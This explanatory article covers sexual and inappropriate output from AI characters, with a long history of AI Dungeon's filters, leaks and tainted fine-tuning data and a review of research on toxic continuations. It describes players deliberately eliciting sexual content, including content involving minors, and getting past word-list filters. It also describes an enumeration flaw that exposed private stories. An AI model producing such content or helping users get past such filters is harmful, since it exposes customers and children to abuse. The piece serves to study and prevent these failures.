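# Sexual and inappropriate output from AI characters in games, companion apps and shops

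## How an AI character reaches a customer and what counts as a failure

An AI character is a language model, a program that writes text, with a name and role chosen by a business. Businesses use them as storytellers in games, companions in phone apps, voices in toys, shopkeepers and customer service agents. Some of these characters have produced sexual or otherwise inappropriate text, sometimes for customers who had asked about something else.

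An AI character usually comes from two companies. The provider, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) or Anthropic (which makes Claude), trains the model and supplies it to others. The deployer is the business that offers the model to customers as its own product or service. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, calls the deployer a "developer", while Anthropic calls it an "operator".

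### How a language model writes

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it takes in all the text so far, which is its context, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply w₁ … wₙ, given a context c, is therefore a product:

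P(w₁ … wₙ | c) = P(w₁ | c) × P(w₂ | c, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | c, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

After the words "The kettle holds two", a model might give "litres" a probability of 0.90, "pints" 0.06 and "cups" 0.03, and spread the last 0.01 over tens of thousands of other tokens. These figures are invented. A real model's probabilities come from training on a very large body of text, which *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022) describes as ranging from Wikipedia articles to online code repositories.

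Changing the context changes the probabilities, so the same model will continue a court judgment differently from a love scene. Because the software draws at random, the same context can lead to different replies on different days, including, very occasionally, an improbable one.

### One reply, from model to customer

Suppose a fictional kitchenware shop, Copper & Thyme, wants an assistant named Juniper on its website. The shop starts with a provider's model that has already been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a smaller, chosen set of text or ratings. OpenAI fine-tunes its models on text in the form of conversations, in which the model supplies only the assistant's words. Copper & Thyme could fine-tune the model again on its past service chats, but a small shop would more likely just write instructions.

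Those standing instructions are the system prompt. They come before the conversation, and the customer usually cannot see them. They are written in ordinary sentences. For example, a system prompt that Anthropic publishes for Claude includes a rule against romantic or sexual content involving minors. The system prompt normally also includes the role description, which gives the character its name and manner.

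When a customer types a question, the shop's software joins all of this into a single text. OpenAI's *harmony response format*, a guide to the layout that the company's gpt-oss models expect, sets out how: a marker and the name of a role open each message, and another marker closes it. With the markers put into words, Juniper's model would receive roughly this:

> *(The provider's message opens.)* You are a language model. Today is Wednesday. *(It closes, and the deployer's message opens.)* You answer questions for customers of Copper & Thyme, a kitchenware shop. Discuss only our products, deliveries and returns. Keep every reply suitable for all ages. Your name is Juniper. You are warm, a little cheeky, and devoted to cast iron. *(It closes, and the customer's message opens.)* Which pan is best for chicken breasts? *(It closes, and the assistant's message opens.)*

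The text stops there, and the tokens the model produces next become Juniper's reply. If the customer writes again, the software resends the whole text with Juniper's first reply included, so the character's earlier words become part of the context for its later ones. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a ChatGPT conversation exceeds that limit, OpenAI shortens it, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know what was removed. A deployer that manages its own conversations also needs a rule for shortening them, and a badly written rule could remove the system prompt.

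The role markers let a provider train the model to rank its instructions. For gpt-oss, OpenAI puts the provider's message above the deployer's and the deployer's above the customer's. Training does not make a model follow this ranking perfectly, and OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its working models did not yet fully match the *Model Spec*. An instruction such as "Keep every reply suitable for all ages" therefore makes suitable replies much more likely but does not guarantee them.

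The model also has very little information about who is using it. OpenAI notes that a model inside another company's product cannot determine whether there is a separate end user, or what that person sees. Without clues in the context, it cannot distinguish a nine-year-old on a parent's tablet from a professional cook.

The deployer may add a filter, a separate program that labels messages as allowed or not. It can check the customer's message before the model runs, the reply before the customer sees it, or both. It will block some acceptable messages and let through some unacceptable ones. A shop's software can also display text that was not meant for customers. For example, the gpt-oss models write out their reasoning before the reply, and OpenAI warns deployers not to show that reasoning to users, because the company has not trained it to the same safety standard and it may contain harmful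 content.

### The same sentence in different settings

The sentence "She locked the bedroom door, put out the lamp and began to unbutton his shirt" is unremarkable in a novel for adults. If a talking bear said it, or if Juniper said it in answer to a question about pans, it would lead to a complaint and possibly a news story.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, treat dependence on setting as the central fact about appropriate behaviour, for both people and AI systems. They argue that a chatbot in a computer game with a mature rating should behave differently from one in a game rated for everyone, and that an assistant for writing fantasy games needs to depict kinds of violence that would be out of place in a kindergarten. They compare the chatbot to a forum moderator, except that the chatbot moderates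 its own content.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly argue, from the philosophy of language, that a single standard is unlikely to suit a chatbot's speech in all contexts. They sort utterances by what each one does, and they are wary of chatbots making "expressives", statements that report a feeling, because it is unclear what feeling a chatbot would be reporting. They allow exceptions depending on context. The category is useful here because a character's output can be unsuitable without being explicit. For example, "I missed you last night" is routine in a companion app but unsettling from a character handling returns for a shop.

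A provider's general rule cannot settle such cases for every deployer. The October 2025 *Model Spec* barred erotica except in scientific, historical, news, artistic or other suitable contexts, and OpenAI kept the power to relax that rule for itself. In one of the document's worked examples, a user asks for a story about sex on a train, and the approved reply is suggestive but leaves out the explicit detail. A toy that told the same story would comply with the provider's rule on erotica but would still have failed. The age of the audience matters even within one product. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) added separate principles for ChatGPT users aged 13 to 17. Copper & Thyme has to set its own standard and write it down, and that standard will probably be stricter than anything the provider enforces.

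### Unprompted output, elicited output and drift

Unprompted output is sexual or unsuitable text that the customer neither asked for nor led up to. If Juniper answers the question about chicken breasts with a remark about the customer's body, the customer has done nothing wrong. The cause may be something the two companies supplied, such as the training text, the fine-tuning, or the words "a little cheeky" in the role description, and the repair belongs there too. A filter on replies might help, but a filter on customers' messages would not, because the question was innocent.

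Elicited output is text that the customer deliberately sought, using messages that made it more probable. The deployer can look for a model trained to refuse more firmly, filter incoming messages or close the account. How much the failure matters depends heavily on who the customer is. An adult who gets a kitchenware shop's assistant to talk sexually does little harm, although screenshots may embarrass the shop, but it is more serious when a child gets a toy to do the same.

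Drift is a gradual move away from the assigned role or limits over many turns. Each message differs only slightly from the one before, so a filter that judges messages one at a time may find nothing to block until late in the conversation. Part of the reason for drift may be that the system prompt becomes a small share of the context. If Juniper's system prompt is 200 words long, it makes up about 3% of the context after sixty messages of 100 words each, and some of the rest is Juniper's own earlier replies. Providers train their models to give instructions extra weight, so the prompt's influence can exceed its share of the text. OpenAI assigns the assistant's earlier messages no authority, but they remain in the context and the next token still depends on them. Developers could try shorter sessions, a repeated system prompt and a filter that examines the whole conversation.

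A screenshot often doesn't show enough to tell these failures apart. The last reply in a long exchange looks unprompted if someone has cropped out the earlier messages, and a customer's screenshot doesn't normally show the system prompt. Only the full log, including the deployer's instructions, is enough to identify the failure, and outsiders rarely get it.

### Why a shop's assistant can write a love scene

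Copper & Thyme has a model that can write seduction scenes, although it has no use for that ability. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) gives the general explanation. A large language model accepts any text on any subject, so some of its abilities stay unknown, even to its maker, until somebody supplies the input that brings them out. Fine-tuning the model for one purpose does not remove its other abilities. The paper's example is AI Dungeon, a text game built on a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 fine-tuned for fantasy role-play, which players could still steer to any topic they liked.

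The researchers also had language models predict which defendants would reoffend, a task they thought nobody should give to a language model. The models used descriptions of defendants from a Florida dataset covering more than 7,000 people. The largest model was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, the risk-scoring algorithm whose scores are in the dataset. Nobody had built the model for this task, but it had picked up the ability through general training, along with a racial bias in its errors.

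Output also varies and is hard to predict, even when the input is fixed. When Ganguli and colleagues asked an AI assistant to tell them something offensive, it listed offences by other AI systems and made up some of the details. They also found that larger models generated steadily more toxic text, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language. That finding is a poor guide to current rates, because it comes from 2022 models and providers now train theirs against written rules such as the *Model Spec*. The point about inputs still applies, because a customer can type anything into an open text box.

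The argument does establish that testing cannot cover every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible messages of twenty tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the sensible ones are far too many to test. The argument is weaker where a deployer gives up the open interface, for instance by letting the assistant choose only among fifty prepared answers. It also gives no reason to think that failures must be frequent. Even if some input will produce a love scene, this could happen to one customer in ten or one in ten million.

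Finding the rate takes measurement. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define the elicitation probability of a query as the chance that one reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They found that many queries which look safe have a small probability above zero. If n queries have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and each gets one reply, the chance of at least one failure is

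1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If every conversation with Juniper carries a 1 in 100,000 risk of failure, a trial of 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of revealing one, while a million conversations with customers will produce about ten. A clean trial is also weaker evidence than it looks, because even if the true rate were 3 in 1,000, a trial of that size would find no failures about one time in twenty.

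Jones and colleagues get more out of a small test by estimating the probability of failure for each query instead of recording only a pass or a fail. On a suitable logarithmic scale, the highest of these probabilities fall close to a straight line, which can be extended to forecast the risk over a much larger number of queries. Forecasts for 90,000 queries from a sample of 900 came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse cases. They studied behaviours such as giving out dangerous chemical information and seeking power, so the figure may not carry over to sexual text. The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same mix as the real ones, so sensible questions about pans from shop staff on a weekday afternoon are a poor guide to what people will say to Juniper at midnight.

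## AI Dungeon from 2019 to 2021

AI Dungeon, the text game that Ganguli and colleagues used as their example, gave a very large audience an open text box before anyone had much experience of what people would type into one. Within days of its relaunch in December 2019, players complained about sexual scenes they had not asked for. Over the next two years its developer, the Utah startup Latitude, tried several controls. Most worked poorly, and the strictest turned many players against the company.

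### A game with no rules of its own

Nick Walton, then a student at Brigham Young University, built the first version of AI Dungeon at a hackathon in spring 2019. According to 50 Years of Text Games' *2019*, a history of the game, it ran on a small release of OpenAI's language model GPT-2, and players chose each action from a menu that the model generated. In November 2019 OpenAI released the full GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with 117 million in the small release. Walton rebuilt the game around the full model and let players type their own actions instead of choosing from a menu.

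He also fine-tuned the model on stories from chooseyourstory.com, a site where amateurs publish interactive fiction, so that it would write like an adventure game. mxdwn's *AI Dungeon 2 is an “Infinite” Text-Based Adventure Game* quotes a post in which Walton explained where the stories came from. *Here Be Dragons*, an article on the game, puts the amount of text at 30 megabytes, or perhaps five million words. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of web text, more than a thousand times as much.

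On each turn, AI Dungeon sent the model the player's latest line, any facts the player had pinned and, once Latitude had enlarged the context, the last eight exchanges. The model then continued the text. Unlike a conventional game, AI Dungeon kept no record of its characters, places and objects, and its programmers did not decide what could happen to them, so Latitude could not remove sexual content by deleting a scene. It could instead change the training text, add to the context, or check the player's input and the model's output.

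The game gained 100,000 players in its first week and had more than a million by February 2020.

### The dragon and the first filters

The fullest contemporary account is Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). Some of the first players discovered that the game wrote sexual scenes fluently, and enjoyed it. Others complained that it introduced sexual content unprompted, for example when they tried to mount a dragon to travel and the story used "mount" in its sexual sense.

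Walton acknowledged the problem on Reddit within days of the launch, writing that several players had sent him examples that left them very uncomfortable and that the company was working on a filter. In those early months players also noticed that the game sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes, and they posted about it to raise the alarm. Latitude therefore had warning of its most serious problem more than a year before it acted firmly. The complaints Wired describes began while the game used GPT-2, although Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) dates the game's content problems from its later move to a stronger model.

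AI Dungeon's first control was an optional "safe mode", which removed the model's suggestions if they contained certain words. Some players said this improved the erotic writing, because the game used analogy and euphemism instead. Nobody measured the effect, but it is plausible. If the story so far is sexual, most of the likely continuations are sexual too. Removing the ones with listed words leaves those that express the same thing indirectly, which many readers would consider better prose.

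In 2020 players noticed another experiment, in which the software replaced the word "rape" with "respect". The swap changed nothing else in the scene, so the text still described an assault but used a misleading word for it. Latitude soon dropped the experiment.

### GPT-3 and an exemption from OpenAI's filters

Latitude gave paying subscribers access to GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, in July 2020, though the 50 Years of Text Games history gives the date as June. One long-standing player told Wired that the jump in storytelling ability was "heavenly" and that the sexual writing also became more creative. Walton told Publishers Weekly (*AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons*, 2020) that the game had more than a million monthly users that summer.

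Latitude could run GPT-2 itself because OpenAI had released it for anyone to download. OpenAI offered GPT-3 only as a paid service, so the players' text now went to OpenAI, which returned the continuation. This meant OpenAI could monitor the text passing through its service and could cut off the game's access to the model.

OpenAI required most GPT-3 customers to use its filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content. It exempted Latitude and used AI Dungeon in its marketing as an example of what the technology could do. Latitude later described the filters as too restrictive for an adventure game because they blocked fantasy violence as well as sex. The exemption therefore had a practical justification, but it left players with only Latitude's own protections, which at that point were a list of words.

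Walton knew this was not enough. In February 2021 he told Utah Business that the company was looking for ways to reduce pornographic content but had not found any. He explained that programmers of an ordinary game start with nothing and add each possibility, whereas with AI "you start out with everything possible" and have to work out the constraints. He preferred to give players ways to avoid what they did not want to see, and did not intend to police their stories.

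The magazine's reporter had turned off safe mode, by then the default, before trying the game. A story about a princess rescuing her kingdom became graphic on the first attempt. The article doesn't include what the reporter typed during the story, which weakens it as evidence of unprompted output.

### The filter of April 2021

OpenAI and Latitude give different accounts of how the crisis began. OpenAI told Wired that in April 2021 a new monitoring system revealed that some players were typing words that led the game to write sexual scenes involving children, and that it asked Latitude to act immediately. Latitude's *OpenAI and Filters*, written after the company had moved to another provider, says Latitude learned early in 2021 that players were publishing such stories and raised the matter with OpenAI. OpenAI then changed its content policy to prohibit them, a decision Latitude agreed with.

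Latitude says OpenAI then gave it a choice between building its own filter in a very short time and adopting OpenAI's filters, which meant losing much of the game. Latitude believed OpenAI might shut it down if it did neither. Both companies had reason to tell the story to their own advantage, since OpenAI had granted the exemption and Latitude had profited from it. But they agree that OpenAI set the terms and Latitude had little time to meet them, which is the part that matters for other deployers.

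Latitude switched on a test version of its own filter on April 26 without telling the players. Some began to see an error message instead of the next part of their story, and guessed at the reason. The next day the company explained that the filter was meant to stop sexual content involving minors.

In practice, the filter also flagged a lot of harmless text. Players got a warning for mentioning an "8-year-old laptop". One player interviewed for Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* had a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle flagged after a swear word. When the same player took the role of a mother, the game would not let her hug her children goodbye before work. Other players posted examples of text that the filter should have caught but missed.

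Techdirt calls the filter a blocklist. A player writing as Aurora, a severe critic of Latitude, described it as a set of regular expressions, which are patterns of characters that software searches for. A pattern that looks for a low number followed by "year-old" would match text about a laptop as well as text about a child, because it doesn't check what the age refers to. Such a filter can also miss a child whose age the story never states.

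Latitude's staff read flagged stories, including private ones, to check whether the filter had flagged them correctly. If a flag looked correct, they could also read the player's other stories for signs of prohibited use. The first version of the system also banned people automatically, and Latitude has since admitted that some of those bans were wrong. Walton told Vice that staff read stories only in "very few cases". The company later said it had to review stories by hand to comply with OpenAI's policy.

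OpenAI withdrew the exemption as well. A spokesperson told Wired that Latitude now had to use OpenAI's filtering technology.

### Counting words in 188,000 adventures

Meanwhile, a player using the name AetherDevSecOps published a security report, *Leak in AI Dungeon made all stories publicly accessible up until April 18th* (2021). The game numbered its stories in sequence, and the upvote function could be made to return a story's full text, even if the story was private. Anyone who knew this could read every story by counting up from one, at about 1,000 requests a minute. The player had reported the same flaw once before, and it had come back.

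Latitude fixed the flaw promptly, but it concedes in *2021 API Vulnerability* that it took too long to tell its players, who learned of the problem from the person who found it.

To show how much was exposed, the player had downloaded all of the roughly 343,000 adventures begun over four days in April and analysed only what people had typed. The analysis excluded opening scenarios, multiplayer games, copied adventures and any adventures after a user's first five. That left 188,000 adventures containing 3.9 million entries, an average of about 21 each.

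The player then searched the entries for words with only a sexual use, found at least one in 59,100 adventures (31.4%), and counted those adventures as explicit. Including words that can be either sexual or innocent raised the total to 87,300 (46.3%).

The report presents both figures as lower bounds because the word lists were incomplete, but that follows only if every match was correct. A single word in one of 21 entries was enough to classify a whole adventure, and people swear for reasons unrelated to sex. The wider figure is more prone to this error, so the 31% is more reliable.

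Neither figure is a proportion of players, although the report describes the larger one as almost half the userbase. If three people write five erotic adventures each and seven people write one ordinary adventure each, 15 of the 22 adventures (68%) are erotic, but only 30% of the people wrote them.

Despite those limits, the count shows that players often typed sexual language, and much of it must have been deliberate. A ban on all sexual content would have affected about a third of the adventures. The count also shows how sensitive the stored stories were, since a thief could have used them for blackmail.

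What it cannot do is separate elicited output from unprompted output. Imagine three players:

- Ana opens her story with an explicit request, and the game complies.
- Ben mounts a dragon, gets a sexual scene he did not want, and types an explicit word in telling the character to stop.
- Carla gets the same scene as Ben, deletes it and carries on with her quest.

The method counts Ana's and Ben's adventures as explicit, although only Ana wanted the explicit scene. It counts Carla's as clean because she removed the explicit text, although she hadn't wanted it any more than Ben had. The figures would therefore miss more of the game's failures if players were better at removing unwanted text.

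Nobody outside Latitude can say how often AI Dungeon produced sexual content that players hadn't requested. This analysis left out the model's words and discarded the opening scenarios. Including the model's words would have helped only if somebody had also read each log in order from the opening scenario. The player deleted the data after compiling the statistics, and Latitude declined to give Wired any figures for sexual content.

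### What was in the training stories

In May 2021, research by another player, Aurora, strengthened the case that Latitude was partly to blame. In *AuroraPurgatio*, Aurora examined the file used for fine-tuning, which held 93 interactive stories that Latitude had picked by hand. A search for key terms found fictional sexual assault and extreme violence, some of it involving characters who were minors. Walton had confirmed on Twitter in December 2019 that the file was the training data and had removed it from the game's public code repository the next day, but older copies could still be recovered there.

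Aurora then checked whether this text still influenced the game. Several of the stories have characters with unusual names, and when Aurora typed those names in, the game put the characters in situations like those in the original stories. Players had joked for some time about how often these characters appeared unprompted. Some writers at chooseyourstory.com, already annoyed to find their work in a public file, had noticed this too.

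The names are good evidence that the fine-tuning still affected the model's output in May 2021. Aurora's claim that it was the primary source of the content Latitude was now punishing users for is harder to support. Testing that claim would require a comparison with the same model without the 93 stories, which Aurora did not have.

Latitude later admitted that it should have screened the stories. It removed the unsafe ones and trained a new model, but the game continued to produce unsafe content, which Latitude attributed to unsafe text in the training data of OpenAI's underlying model. Latitude says some players were banned for passages they did not write. It had treated unprompted output as if the player had elicited it, and its filter looked for forbidden text but could not determine whether the player had prompted it.

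### The players' objections and Latitude's reply

Most of the players whom Vice and Wired interviewed accepted that Latitude had to act against sexual content involving children, but they objected to how it did so, especially to strangers reading private fiction. One man told Vice that he used the game to explore fantasies his wife did not share, as an alternative to being unfaithful. Another player, who had survived sexual abuse as a child, found it therapeutic to build a scene that could be paused or edited at will, and compared the new policy to discovering a hidden camera in the bedroom. Others agreed with the rule but feared that many more would follow.

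Latitude replied that it would continue to allow consensual adult content, violence and profanity. Walton told Vice that the mistaken flags were errors the company would correct, and that every technology company faces a tension between users' freedom and community safety. Latitude had about 20 employees, which may explain some of the confusion but does not explain why the company launched the filter unannounced or, according to Utah Business, made no further statement for the next three weeks.

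In that time the game's rating in the Google Play store fell from a high of 4.8 to 2.6. A new competitor, NovelAI, gathered more than 6,000 people on its Discord server within days, before it had a product. It planned to use an openly available model, which would put it beyond OpenAI's control.

The fear that strangers would read private stories soon proved justified. On May 27, 2021, Latitude learned that about 100 extracts from players' stories had appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Latitude's *Taskup Data Incident* traces them to a contractor who was labelling text to help OpenAI detect sexual content involving children. OpenAI had passed on the stories without Latitude's knowledge or permission. Latitude needed OpenAI's approval for what it told players, and says this contributed to the delay in telling them.

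### The rules since then

In August 2021, Latitude ended manual review and reached a new agreement with OpenAI. Under the agreement, which Techdirt describes, the software would send text that triggered OpenAI's filter to a model that Latitude ran itself, instead of blocking it. OpenAI's restrictions did not apply to that model. Its responses were slower, but players could continue their stories.

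Latitude has since changed its main provider and says the game no longer depends on any single one. Its current rules treat private stories differently from published ones. Latitude's *How does content moderation work?* states that unpublished single-player stories do not lead to flags, suspensions or bans. One limit still applies to the AI in private play, a filter that blocks text promoting or glorifying the sexual exploitation of children. The software generates several replies to each entry, so the player can receive another if one fails the filter. If none passes, the player sees an explanation, and no staff member looks at the story.

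Published work must meet Latitude's *Community Guidelines*, which sort it into Everyone, Teen, Mature and Unrated. Unrated work may include explicit scenes between consenting adults.

Latitude has also abandoned the original safe mode. In *Managing content safety in AI Dungeon*, the company admits that players sometimes encountered uncomfortable situations with safe mode on, and that it had not handled the problem well. An outside firm, Hive, now scores the model's replies, and each player chooses a threshold of Safe, Moderate or Mature, roughly equivalent to the film ratings PG, PG-13 and R. New players start on Safe. This handles the dragon example better than the word list could, because the software judges each reply against the player's chosen threshold.

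Latitude says that players now rarely have trouble with its filters, but it has not published error rates. Its privacy promise also makes filter errors harder to find. According to Latitude's *Does the team behind AI Dungeon read my unpublished content?*, staff read what players type only if the players give permission or submit it as feedback. Players have a reason to report unwanted scenes, but not forbidden scenes they deliberately got past the filter.

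## Why sexual content appears unasked

Latitude's filters acted on sexual scenes only after the model had written them. The model wrote them because they were likely continuations of the text in its context, and the customer's message is sometimes only a small part of that text.

### A reply as a likely continuation

For an AI character, the probability of a reply has the form

P(reply | instructions, role, conversation)

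The customer writes only one side of the conversation, and the model's training determines how probable each reply is. A customer can therefore get a sexual reply because of a role description they have never seen or web pages the provider collected years earlier.

Suppose a fantasy game has a character called Mara who runs the village forge, and a player asks her to mend a sword. To see what the role description does, imagine that the model's training text held only two kinds of story, adventures and romances. The probability that Mara flirts is then an average over the two kinds, weighted by how well each fits the context:

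P(flirt | context) = P(adventure | context) × P(flirt | adventure) + P(romance | context) × P(flirt | romance)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the plain description of Mara suggests an adventure with probability 0.98 and a romance with probability 0.02, and that characters flirt at such a moment in 0.1% of adventures and 30% of romances. The chance of a flirtatious reply is then 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.30, or about 0.7%.

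Now the game's writer adds that Mara is strikingly beautiful. If 5% of adventures and 40% of romances introduce a character that way, the phrase is eight times as common in romances. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a romance rise eightfold, from 2:98 to 16:98, or about 14%. The chance that Mara flirts rises to 4.3%, six times what it was, even though the player has only asked about a sword.

A real model computes each token's probability from the whole context, not from a list of two genres, and there is no simple way to tell how much a particular phrase contributed. The simplified version still shows why a genre label such as "dark romance", or a personality such as "a little cheeky", can affect replies on unrelated subjects. Once Mara has flirted, her reply makes a romance look even more likely, which is one way drift can begin.

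### Ubisoft's attractive character

The game publisher Ubisoft had this problem with NEO NPC, a prototype it showed at the 2024 Game Developers Conference. Players could talk freely to its non-player characters (NPCs), which are characters the game controls. A small team in Paris built the prototype with a language model from Inworld and facial animation software from Nvidia. Virginie Mosser, the narrative director, wrote each character's backstory, personality and way of speaking. Mélanie Lopez Malet, a data scientist, then used instructions and guardrails to make the model behave like the character Mosser had written.

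Malet describes this as conditioning the model's word statistics on the character's backstory. She says that when the team created a physically attractive female character, "its answers veered towards flirtatious and seductive, so we had to reprogram it".

Ubisoft presents the incident as an example of bias and stereotypes in the model. That explanation fits the mechanism well, because nobody had written that the character should be seductive. But the only evidence is one remark in an article on the company's own website. The article doesn't give the wording of the role, the number of conversations or what the testers typed, and a tester who flirted first would have made flirtatious answers more likely. Ubisoft reports no comparison with the same character without the description of her looks, or with a man given the same description, though asking either one the same questions could have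 settled the matter.

The team's method is still useful to other deployers. While talking to a character called Lisa, the developers kept asking whether Lisa would really say this, and if not, they looked for what had gone wrong in the model. Their filters on players' messages could not have caught this fault. Ubisoft doesn't explain what the reprogramming involved. One easy option in a game is to leave a character's looks out of the role description, since the player can already see them on the screen.

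Other research suggests that the role affects how often a character misbehaves. *Stereotypically Yours* (2026), a study of race-coded AI companions, cites earlier work by Wei and colleagues, who found that AI character platforms often produced unsafe responses and that these varied with the character's demographics. In a test of Character.AI, a service with a large catalogue of characters, *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) left out characters with names like "Toxic Girlfriend" because they could inflate the results. It used two companions it considered neutral, a boyfriend and a girlfriend, and still classed 35.7% of the replies in 1,586 exchanges as harmful. That figure covers all kinds of harm, not just sexual content. The boyfriend is also neutral only compared with characters like "Toxic Girlfriend", since the role makes romance likely.

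### What the training text contains

Models pick up these associations mostly from web pages. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, used GPT-4o to label a million pages from each of three collections that developers use for training. They classed 2.2% of the pages in Common Crawl, a largely unfiltered copy of the web, as harmful sexual content. The share was 0.5% in C4 and 0.9% in FineWeb, two collections whose makers had removed pages containing certain sexual and hateful words.

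Most of the sexual content in Common Crawl was explicit pornography, whereas about half of what remained in C4 and FineWeb was subtler, such as racy descriptions of people. Such descriptions could link a woman's looks with seduction, and a list of forbidden words often misses them.

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) tested whether training text of this kind changes what a model writes. The researchers took 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half and had language models continue from the first half. They tested GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and two modes of a model called CTRL, none of them trained to refuse. Each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for every opening. A commercial classifier, Perspective API, estimated the probability that a reader would find each continuation toxic, and the researchers counted those that scored 0.5 or more.

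Depending on the model, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts was between 44% and 60% after a non-toxic opening, and between 82% and 90% after a toxic one. The chance for a single reply is lower. If every opening carried the same risk, a 50% chance over 25 attempts would mean about 2.7% per attempt.

The openings were also less ordinary than they look. The researchers drew equal numbers of sentences from four bands of toxicity, so about half of the full sentences were toxic. Only about 22,000 openings were toxic by themselves, which means at least a third of the "non-toxic" openings came from sentences that became toxic when complete. Some ended with a phrase such as "full of", which an insult is fairly likely to follow. A random sample of web sentences would probably have produced lower rates.

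Gehman and colleagues then trained copies of GPT-2 further on different text. The original model produced at least one toxic continuation for 48% of the non-toxic openings. Training on non-toxic documents lowered the figure to 23%, and training on toxic documents raised it to 77%. Because the starting model and the openings were the same, the training text must have caused the difference. Aurora had no such comparison for AI Dungeon's fine-tuning stories. Gehman and colleagues also set the probability of every word on a list of swear words and slurs to zero, which only reduced the original model's figure from 48% to 43%.

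Toxicity depended on the opening text as well as the training. Without any opening, CTRL in its Wikipedia mode wrote much less toxic text than the other models, but after the non-toxic web openings its figure was 44%, close to theirs. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a later language model, also reported that the toxicity of a continuation closely followed that of its opening. It added that even one toxic suggestion in a hundred would be a serious problem for a product.

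Toxicity scores are a poor measure of sexual content, though. The classifier relies partly on individual words, so it may score a swear word high and a politely written seduction low. The researchers judged 100 of GPT-2's outputs themselves and agreed with the classifier on 80 of them.

Mendu and colleagues report a separate figure for sexual text. They collected 10,376 openings from web pages and had six models complete them. The models were versions of Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3.2 and Mistral's 7B model, again not trained to refuse. The table gives the average rate of harmful sexual continuations.

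| How the labeller classed the opening | Harmful sexual continuations |
|---|---|
| Safe | 1.35% |
| Safe, or on a sensitive topic without being harmful | 10.73% |
| Already harmful | 79.94% |

Sensitive topics include sexual health advice and relationship education. An unobjectionable context can therefore greatly raise the risk of unasked-for sexual content, which matters for a character who discusses dating or sells underwear.

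The researchers had each model pick its most probable token at every step instead of drawing at random, so the sexual continuations cannot be blamed on an unlucky draw. But they deliberately cut each extract at the point most likely to lead to harmful text, so the 1.35% would overstate the risk from an ordinary question, even for these models.

### Changing one word in the opening

In *Algorithmic bias* (2025), Wyer and Black of Durham University ran the kind of comparison that is missing from the Ubisoft case. They used fifteen short openings, such as "Women can" and "Why are men so", made from five patterns, each with "men", "women" and "people". They collected 2,000 completions of each opening in February 2021, then did the same with newer versions in January and again in April 2022, for a total of 90,000. Although the paper is recent, the models are early ones, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

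A program then grouped the completions by topic. None of the fifteen openings mentioned sex or violence, but for those about women, the largest topic was sexualised violence, followed by abortion. Together, these two made up 24% of the completions in the fifteen largest topics. For the openings about men, the leading topics were God and superheroes, which made up 56% on the same measure. Sexualised violence did not appear among the topics for men or for people in general.

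The 24% leaves out the smaller topics, so it is not a share of everything the models wrote about women. The topics also don't measure attitude, so a completion condemning rape would probably be grouped with one blaming the victims. The paper's randomly chosen examples do include victim-blaming, however. Wyer and Black acknowledge that their program can produce different topics from the same data on another run. A phrase like "Why are women so" is also much more like the start of an online rant than a question to a shop assistant.

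The openings differed by only one word, so the gap between men and women must come from what the models had learned about that word. A similar gap could appear when a deployer changes a character from a man to a woman and leaves the rest of the role description unchanged. Wyer and Black also found that toxic completions about women became more common over the three runs, while those about men became less common. By then, OpenAI had begun training its models on human ratings, partly to reduce harmful output.

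### What people ask for

Chatbots write much of their sexual text because users ask for it. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) studied 573,453 English conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. They came from free chatbots, running on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, that the Allen Institute for AI offered the public in return for permission to publish the conversations. The researchers used another OpenAI model, o4-mini, to classify whether the user was asking for fiction, fan fiction or sexually explicit material, based on the first three exchanges of each conversation.

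About a third of the conversations, 195,271, involved fiction. Of these, 49% were fan fiction and 27% were explicit, with some overlap.

Two per cent of the fiction users produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations, and when the researchers counted only one conversation per user, fiction's share of the total fell from 34% to 7.1%. People could use the chatbots without an account, which may have attracted those who wanted material that other services refused. But the labels probably miss some explicit requests, because the model found only 69% of the explicit conversations in a sample of 300 that the researchers also labelled by hand.

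These percentages measure what users ask for. Like the word count from AI Dungeon, they don't measure how often a model produces a sexual scene unasked, so the 27% is not a failure rate.

### Models trained to refuse

Most commercial characters run on models that providers have fine-tuned to refuse certain requests, so the rates for untrained models are a poor estimate for them. Fine-tuning directly changes which text a model is likely to produce, and it probably makes unprompted sexual text much rarer. But training a model to refuse sexual requests may help less when nobody has made one.

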